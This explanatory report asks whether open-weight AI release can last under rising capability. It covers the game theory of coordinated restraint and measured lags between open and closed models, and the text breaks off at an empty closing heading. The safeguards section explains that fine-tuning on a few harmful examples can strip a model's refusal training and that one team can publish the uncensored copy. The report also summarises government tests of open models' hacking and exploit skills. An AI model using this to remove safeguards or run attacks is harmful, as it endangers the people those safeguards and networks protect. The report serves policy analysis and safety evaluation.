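# Can open-source AI survive rising capability and social pressure? The coordination problem in restricting open weights

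## What open-weight release is and what it would mean for it to survive

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change it. A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many layers to produce a probability for each word that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in those layers, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the result of that spending is contained in the weights, so anyone with a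 copy can use the model without paying to develop it.

A closed model is one that people can use only through an interface its developer controls. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, the weights stay on servers the company controls, and every request and response travels over the internet through Anthropic's systems. Closed models vary in how much access they allow. OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 to their own purposes without giving them the weights, while some developers offer a model only inside a single application.

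Kimi K3 and similar models are not open source in the strict sense, though newspapers, companies and legislators commonly call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it and a licence to use, change and redistribute it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and enough information about the training data for others to repeat the training. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models come with all of this, but few others do, and The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) points out that there is no single accepted definition of an "open" model. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it does not make a model open, because people who have only the weights cannot see what the model learned from or why it behaves as it does.

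His complaint matters a good deal for science but less for the risks of release, because *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights lets someone repurpose a model. Licences do little to prevent this. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but they allegedly served Chinese military purposes anyway.

People have good reasons to want the file itself. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone else. Speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can adapt a model to it. Researchers who don't have hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can study, test and build on someone else's.

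### What the developer gives up

A developer can put safeguards against misuse in two places. It can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, such as explaining how to culture a pathogen. It can also put safeguards around the model by filtering questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and closing abusers' accounts. Publishing the weights removes this second group, because people can then run copies on their own computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer then cannot see abuse happening or trace a particular harm back to its source. The framework is unlikely to be biased against open release, since the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

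The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of data to change what it does. A law firm might use a few thousand contracts to improve a model's drafting. Someone else can use harmful questions paired with compliant answers, and each pass makes the model a little less likely to refuse. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of such examples can be enough, and even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the refusals by accident. Not every abuser needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for anyone to download. Researchers call the ability of a safeguard inside the weights to withstand such changes tamper resistance, and they have not yet found a way to make it reliable.

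Repair goes the way of monitoring. When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it corrects the copy on its servers and every user has the correction at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who is exploiting the flaw has every reason not to. (Ordinary software has this trouble too, though there the user usually wants the patch.)

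Open weights are also hard to withdraw after release. According to Stanford HAI, a US Commerce Department export-control order in 2026 forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A similar order against Moonshot might have stopped the company's service but would have left every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 working. Hugging Face, the central repository where developers post open models, can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such deletion as a significant barrier to casual abusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted.

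The size of the largest open models weakens this point somewhat. Kimi K3 is impractical to run on local hardware, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. People without a large server must therefore use it through a hosting company, which can filter traffic and ban users much as Anthropic does. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But the developer does not control this safeguard, and it weakens as hardware improves and engineers learn to compress big models onto small machines.

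Releasing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing spam and offensive output among other worries, and published the weights nine months later. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, which left it able to stop at any point before the full weights were public. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and posted the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

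Other things being equal, an irreversible step calls for more caution than a reversible one, because waiting keeps both options open. But delay also deprives users of a model's benefits, and it may not improve safety at all if a similar model is already public. A common test is therefore marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this test as one useful approach but notes that successive releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Because each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, a regulator who applied the test faithfully could approve a series of releases whose combined risk she would have rejected in a single release.

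Some of a model's capabilities can spread even if its weights stay private. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Google makes its open Gemma models from its closed Gemini models this way, and this is uncontroversial. Distilling a competitor's model can breach the competitor's terms of service, and Americans regularly accuse Chinese developers of it, though RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. The new model has its own weights, which its maker can publish, and it lacks the filters and monitoring around the original.

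### From Llama to Kimi K3

Developers were releasing model weights openly before they began withholding them. RedMonk traces open release to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in June 2018. OpenAI kept GPT-2 closed at first and later opened it. GPT-3, released in 2020, stayed closed, and most of the best American models after it were also closed as the commercial value of language models became clear.

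Meta was the main exception. It gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights publicly within about a week. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Özcan and colleagues note that Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4.

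By then attention had moved to China. DeepSeek, a company few outsiders knew, published a strong model at Christmas 2024 and followed it in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks. In late January the chip maker Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. It had also fine-tuned versions of them as an attacker might, and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

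In 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a report by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 on Hugging Face's summer survey, compares the largest open models released each month from January to July. The largest Chinese model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but Chinese models were also popular. Families such as Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek held most of the top places on Hugging Face by the autumn, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), and other developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen.

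Meta changed course twice. In April 2026 it launched a closed flagship model, Muse Spark. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* reports that Meta then released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, on 10 August. According to RedMonk, Meta only announced Glimmer in August, with the weights "coming soon", and then announced a newer version before they had arrived. The difference matters because a model is still closed until its developer releases the weights. Neither change affected the many copies of the old Llama weights that other people still have.

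### Three meanings of survival

The same goes for every model that developers have already published, which will survive whatever anyone decides. The supply of new models could end, especially of models near the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Those are a small part of the open field. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to figures in 华尔街见闻. Hardly anyone proposes to stop the release of small models. For the large ones, "survive" can mean three things.

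Survival can mean that open release stays lawful. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in June that they feared American rules would restrict or ban open models, on purpose or inadvertently. RedMonk reports that the next month the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Under such a ban, Moonshot could still publish its models in China, and anyone outside the United States could download them. A law that never mentions open weights could inadvertently ban them by requiring every developer to monitor its users or be able to switch its model off, since nobody who publishes weights could comply.

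A second meaning of survival is that open models stay near the frontier. This is measured by the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it, which 凤凰网 puts at two to five months on one composite ranking. RedMonk doubts that parity is the right measure. In its view, the closed models of November 2025 crossed a threshold of usefulness, open models have since crossed it too, and the remaining difference is unimportant for many tasks. If so, open models could fall well behind and still have plenty of users. They could also fall behind and still be dangerous, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and the state of the defences, not on its rank.

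In the last sense, survival means that releasing weights remains financially viable. A downloaded copy earns its developer nothing directly, and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Developers who do give models away mostly hope to sell something else, such as chips or cloud services, or have investors or a state behind them. When their finances or business plans change, they can stop releasing weights without any law requiring it, as Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed suggests.

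One of the three can hold while another fails. Open release might stay legal in a country where no company will pay for the next training run, or one government might subsidise it while another bans it. A state that wanted to end open release everywhere would face a coordination problem, because a single developer or state willing to release a comparable model could supply everyone. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release. A developer or state that holds back alone therefore gives up users and influence, and may gain little safety.

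## Why restricting open weights is a collective problem

Each developer near the frontier decides for itself whether to publish its weights, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for these decisions in Europe, the United States, China or Britain. Philosophers and economists studied situations like this before large language models existed. Their results explain much of why restraint is difficult, but also give some reasons to think it is less difficult than people suppose.

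### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. In one example, scientists have accidentally created a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Each scientist acts unselfishly on an honest estimate of what would be best, but the one with the most favourable estimate of publishing decides for everyone. The larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the truth. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

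Suppose N developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each independently has a probability p of misjudging this and publishing. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers and p = 0.1, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%, even though each developer has a 90% chance of judging correctly. With twenty developers, it is 88%.

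Developers are not equally inclined to publish. Suppose one of the ten is determined and has a 90% chance of publishing, while the other nine have a 10% chance each. The chance of at least one release is now 96%. A rule that stops the nine cautious developers lowers it only to 90%, while a rule that stops only the determined one lowers it to 61%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general enough to matter for policy, because the developers and states most likely to accept restrictions are the ones whose restraint makes the least difference.

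The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers read many of the same test results and watch their rivals. If all ten shared a single judgment, the chance of a release would be 10% rather than 65%. The formula also leaves out self-interest, because Bostrom and colleagues wanted to show that the problem arises even among altruists. A company that expects publication to bring it customers for its chips or cloud services may publish even if it thinks the release would be harmful.

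A blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the agents in this model are naive. A careful developer would notice that her choice matters only if everyone else has held back. The others would then presumably have judged the release harmful, which should make her doubt her own opinion. But if everyone reasons this way, holding back no longer shows what a developer thinks, which undermines the reasoning. The post's solution is for each person who favours release to act on that opinion only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the correct probability of acting on a favourable impression is about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful release would then go ahead about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if everyone followed first impressions, and a beneficial release would be missed about 18% of the time. A simple majority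 vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful reasoning by each developer is therefore a poor substitute for a joint decision, even when none of them gains privately by going first.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to reach a joint decision. Developers could pool their evidence, though the evidence itself is sometimes dangerous to share. They could also hold a vote and abide by it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. But a vote among those able to release a near-frontier model would exclude everyone who chose not to build one because they thought it was a bad idea. A participant might also ignore the result and release its model anyway.

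Obeying the law is another way to defer to a joint decision. It works well inside one country, where a legislature can replace many separate judgments with one. But the problem recurs between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an open release is the most likely to permit it, and people everywhere else can then download the weights.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse does much harm, relying partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now call progress began with someone defying the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues respond that society may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse happened to bring the amount of dissent closer to the right level. The same may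 be true of most open models. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to keep their best work closed, so a few developers who publish too readily could be correcting that bias. This is less reassuring for a model that would help people start a pandemic, because one mistaken release could do more harm than many good releases had done good.

### Restraint as a public good

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Keeping a dangerous capability out of general circulation is a public good. The usual theory assumes that the amount provided is the sum of what each person contributes, and it predicts that people will contribute too little because they hope to rely on the efforts of others.

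*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes cases in which a community does not get the sum of its members' contributions. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest contribution. Open models work roughly like this, since users everywhere can have the best one that anybody publishes. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Restrictions on open models follow the weakest-link rule, because people can download from whichever country is laxest. If xᵢ is how strictly country i limits open release, everyone's protection is X = min xᵢ.

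Hirshleifer showed that people fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more when contributions add up, and most under the best-shot rule. Someone who contributes less to a weakest-link good reduces the amount he gets himself, and he cannot count on others to make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* tested these rules by having people play games, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

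In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) considered two contributors, each with a maximum he would be willing to give even if the other gave far more. Both give the lower of the two maximums, because anything the more willing contributor added beyond it would be wasted. Similarly, two states that trusted each other completely would still restrict open weights only as much as the less worried state wanted.

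The strict rule is a slight exaggeration. Hirshleifer also described intermediate cases, in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still count. Open release is probably one of these, because a state whose developers are ahead can delay a capability by holding back, even if a laxer state will reach it later. Economists call such goods "weaker-link", and *Transnational Public Goods* shows that countries can design arrangements for them that leave everyone better off and that no member gains by breaking.

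### A game between two states

A state also gains by being the one that releases. The following game includes that gain, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Two states each decide whether to allow open release of models at some level of capability. A state that allows it alone gains 3, in users, influence and business for its companies. If both allow it, they compete and each gains 1. If at least one allows it, both also suffer harm H, because the weights are then available everywhere. If neither does, both get 0.

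| State A | State B | Payoffs (A, B) | H = 0.5 | H = 2 | H = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Allows | Restricts | 3 − H, −H | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, −2 | −2, −5 |
| Restricts | Allows | −H, 3 − H | −0.5, 2.5 | −2, 1 | −5, −2 |
| Allows | Allows | 1 − H, 1 − H | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 | −4, −4 |

When H is 0.5, both states do better with open release than without it, so there is no problem to solve, and a treaty against open release would leave both worse off.

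When H is 2, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B restricts release, A gets 1 by allowing it and 0 by restricting it. If B allows release, A gets −1 by allowing it too and −2 by restricting it. A therefore does better by allowing release whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with −1, although each would get 0 if they both restricted release. Promises alone do not help, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

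When H is 5, a state that expects the other to restrict no longer wants to allow release alone, since that would give it −2 instead of 0. But if it expects the other to allow release, it does better to allow it too, because the harm will happen anyway and it would at least gain the business. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Joint restraint lasts only as long as each state trusts the other to restrict.

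The game is a prisoner's dilemma when H is between 1 and 3. Above 3, a state should restrict if it thinks the other state is more than 1/(H − 2) likely to restrict too. This threshold falls from two in three at H = 3.5 to one in three at H = 5 and one in ten at H = 12. Rising capability can therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as more urgent, because states with more to fear from a release have less reason to cheat.

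Rising capability will end the dilemma only if the harm grows faster than the reward for going first. If both doubled, the two states would stay in the dilemma with higher stakes. Before it ends, there is also a period when models are dangerous enough for states to regret open release but not dangerous enough to deter any of them from allowing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to expect the threat of biological weapons to get governments through this period. In a July 2026 statement on open weights published by Anthropic, he wrote that limited cooperation to prevent AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

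### Disagreement, free copies and cheating

The game assumes that both states know H and agree about it. Suppose instead that one state estimates H at 5 and the other at 2. The less worried state will allow release whatever the other does, so the more worried one does better to follow (−4 is better than −5). By its own estimate, each is worse off than it would be under joint restraint. A payment from the more worried state to the other could secure that restraint. The less worried state would need more than 1 to give up releasing alone, and the more worried one would pay up to 4 to move from mutual release to mutual restraint. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) reports a similar result when players do not know each other's costs: lowering the cost of contributing for even one player benefits them all. Diplomats may do better to focus on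 the most reluctant state than on tighter rules for those that have already agreed.

People disagree about H even within one country. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter published by NVIDIA, concedes that open weights carry real risks but argues that defenders need advanced models because attackers already use them. Amodei answers that such models are at least as likely to favor attackers. He fears that someone with a capable model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against one would take years. A government that believed the letter would put H low, perhaps below zero, and one that believed Amodei would put it very high. Neither side has settled the question, and Amodei wants testing before release to answer it. Better evidence about harm would inform each government's own policy and also bring governments' estimates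 closer together, which would make both the curse and the game milder.

The game also leaves out what a state gains from other people's open models. Open weights are free to everyone, so a state that releases nothing can still use its neighbour's. Suppose this is worth 1.5 to the state. When the neighbour allows release, the state now gets 1.5 − H by holding back and 1 − H by allowing release too, so it holds back. If H is below 3, the likely result is that one state supplies open models and the others use them. If H is above 3, no state wants to release whatever the others do, so restraint doesn't depend on trust. Free models therefore weaken the pressure to join a race, but they also weaken the demand for an agreement, because a country that benefits from them and sees only modest harm (below 1.5 in this example) has no reason to ask its neighbour to stop.

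Verification is hard, even though a state cannot allow an open release in secret. Other states will notice the release within hours, but by then they can do nothing about the copies. A state might also claim that the model fell below the agreed threshold, or that someone leaked it, as happened to the first Llama. Bostrom and colleagues recall that only four governments were thought to know the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, when the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked it out and published it. The main penalty for cheating is the loss of future cooperation on the next generation of models. This matters more to a government that expects to deal with the same partners for years than to one that thinks the current generation will decide everything.

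### What delay is worth

An agreement may be far off or may fail. The strongest argument for restricting weights anyway is that publication can't be undone, so it can be worth waiting to learn more. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 2 and a 20% chance of doing a harm of 6. The expected value is 0.4, so a developer that had to decide today should publish. If the developer instead waits until it knows which outcome will occur, and publishes only in the good case, the expected value is 1.6. Waiting therefore adds 1.2, minus any loss from the delay.

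But this assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime. If nine other developers each have a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 61%, and the value of waiting falls to a little under 0.5, which is still positive. The more developers there are, the less each gains by waiting, though each gives up just as much.

Unilateral restraint does delay open access to new capabilities when the developers holding back are ahead. Companies that keep the best models closed already do this, whatever their motives, which is why open models lag behind closed ones in capability. This delay is called a preparation window because its value depends on how defenders use it.

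Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine this for software flaws in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a laboratory chooses when to give a new model to a defender and when to give it to an attacker, and the two then race over the same vulnerabilities. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender takes longer because it has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker keeps its time advantage. If neither gets it, both still have the previous generation, so the defender gains no lead. The defender does best when it gets the model first and the public gets it later. The values for what each model can do came from a panel of language models simulating expert forecasters, so the general mechanism deserves more confidence than any particular number.

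Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds the possibility that attackers get a similar model elsewhere. He assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute at some rate λ per year, so the chance they still lack one after t years is e^(−λt), and that defenders do so at their own rate. In his illustrative baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders 1.43. After one year of restriction, the chance of still lacking the capability is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, these are also their respective gains from an immediate release. Under these assumptions, restriction delays defenders more than it delays attackers.

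Casual abusers, by contrast, cannot steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, so their λ is close to zero and a release gives them nearly the full capability. This is the best reply to the claim that restriction is pointless because determined people will get around it. Restriction still works against casual abusers, and its value depends on how much damage they could do.

Commey also gives the probability that a head start for selected defenders works, meaning that they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, this probability is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With the baseline rates, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it succeeds about 11% of the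 time, and so would an unlimited head start.

Commey compared policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before open release in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for keeping the model closed to 32.3%, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7%. The more useful finding is that the best policy depended on how much harm casual abusers did. Keeping the model closed came out best in 2.5% of cases where that harm was lowest and in 38.2% where it was highest.

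### When one state acts alone

Most of the political argument has been about a cruder measure, a ban by one country. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that if the United States banned a Chinese model and China did not, a criminal could very easily keep using it, while law-abiding American companies would lose the model and the products they had built on it. Amodei agrees, which strengthens the case because the two are opponents on a related question, where Lambert accuses him of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would do nothing about misuse, because the people who worry him are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

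R Street Institute's *Model Panic* proposes testing whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere. A ban on business use clearly fails this test. A ban on release is less clear-cut because it can remove a model from the world's supply, though how much it removes depends on which country adopts it. The leading open models in 2026 are Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights would remove little that people could not replace, while a Chinese ban would remove a great deal. In the earlier arithmetic, China is closer to the determined developer, and the United States has mostly been discussing how to restrict the other nine.

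An American ban would also have drawbacks at home. A Brookings commentary, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), argues that rules penalising open weights would favour the companies selling closed models and give other countries the lead in open ones. A unilateral ban might still be justified if the capability were dangerous enough and no comparable model were available abroad, even if it kept the capability from spreading for only a few months. But a government would have to show that there was no foreign substitute, and in 2026 that would often be difficult.

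Concentration of power is a more troubling objection, because an international agreement would not remove it. The post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models pose a very serious danger, which no company or government can defend against alone. But it also describes them as one of the few checks on the power of the leading laboratories, and says losing them would be a tragedy. A more effective ban would concentrate power more. If only one country bans open models, people elsewhere can still build on them, but if every country does, everyone depends on the few companies that own the closed ones.

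The game can include this by subtracting c from both states' payoffs for joint restraint, so that each gets −c instead of 0. The dilemma then holds for H between 1 + c and 3 + c, so models must be more dangerous before an agreement is worth having or will hold. Commey accounts for this with a cost for the failure or political capture of controlled systems. Raising that cost across the range he tried reduced the share of cases in which keeping the model closed was best from 25.8% to 12.7%. However, a government may not count the concentration of power as a cost if it expects to hold that power.

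Having every laboratory publish everything could end the race, but it would need the same cooperation as universal restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses an ideal case in which every laboratory shares its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and none has a reason to race. In a version with three laboratories, full publication lowers the share of research to 0.06%, the level they would choose if they coordinated, whereas removing only the contest between them leaves it at 0.33%. But any research that a laboratory keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again, and if the sharing is confined to one country, that country must also keep foreigners out.

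### Who would have to agree

Lambert concludes that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world is not close to one. The agreement may not need to be global, but it has to include the states where somebody can train a near-frontier model and would publish it. At present these are few, and an agreement among more states would require more trust. In the game at H = 5, a state needs a one-in-three chance that the other will restrict. With ten states and similar payoffs, it needs a one-in-three chance that all nine others will, so if they decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to restrict. Lambert observes that the rising cost of training has not so far reduced the number of organisations able to do it.

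Katja Grace doubts that coordination is as hard as it sounds. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, she asks what prevents people from agreeing not to build more dangerous AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that it threatens humanity while they race to build it. They are rich, clever and extremely well connected, and she finds it hard to believe that they couldn't arrange a mutual pause if they wanted one. China's leader would have to take part, but she sees no reason to assume that he can't be persuaded or that he wants nothing they could offer.

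Her questions are useful because people often assert the difficulty without explaining it. She would be largely right in the assurance game, where the states want the same outcome and lack only confidence in each other, but wrong in the prisoner's dilemma, where they have a reason to cheat however much they talk. Open weights are also a harder case than hers. Her four executives run companies whose best models are closed, and a pause among them would leave Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai free to publish. Her optimism could apply to those companies only if they, and the government whose laws they obey, believed that H is large.

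## How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have tried to measure how many months open models trail closed ones in capability. Their estimates for 2026 range from a little over three months to about seven, depending mostly on what they tested and how sure they wanted to be that an open model had caught up.

### From test scores to months

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch's researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that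 date.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November. Judging by these scores alone, closed models had passed K2.6's level by 18 November at the latest, so the lag was at least five months. But the scores are uncertain, and the range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. Epoch therefore resampled its benchmark results at random, recalculated the index for each sample, and treated an open model as level with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of samples.

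This rule resolves uncertainty in favour of open models. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher would raise the average lag to six months. The average gap of 8 points also supports the longer figure, since it is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because it compares an average over nearly three years with one over five months. Individual lags have also varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis using the WeirdML benchmark, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months.

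*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer writing as yaroslavvb, applies a similar method to a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

### The lag in hacking

A general score is a poor guide to any particular danger, so government institutes test hacking ability directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

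AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or taking apart a finished program to see how it works. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically minded beginner, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI reran the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens for each, the same models matched.

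A real attack requires many such skills in the right order. AISI tests this on simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't the best closed model when it came out.

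AISI estimated from GLM-5.2's two results that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. It had earlier estimated 6 to 10 months from unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly.

AISI cautions that it has few simulated networks, so it gives them less weight in the estimate than the narrow tasks. The networks also contain no defenders who might notice an intruder. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

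The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps if they have many possible targets, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

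Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made an earlier, bolder claim in June, reporting that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

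The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published UK AISI / CAISI (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage between crashing the program and "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target. The table adds the leading American models' average score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

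| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited fully | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, and their overall rating of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

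### A calendar for the April jump

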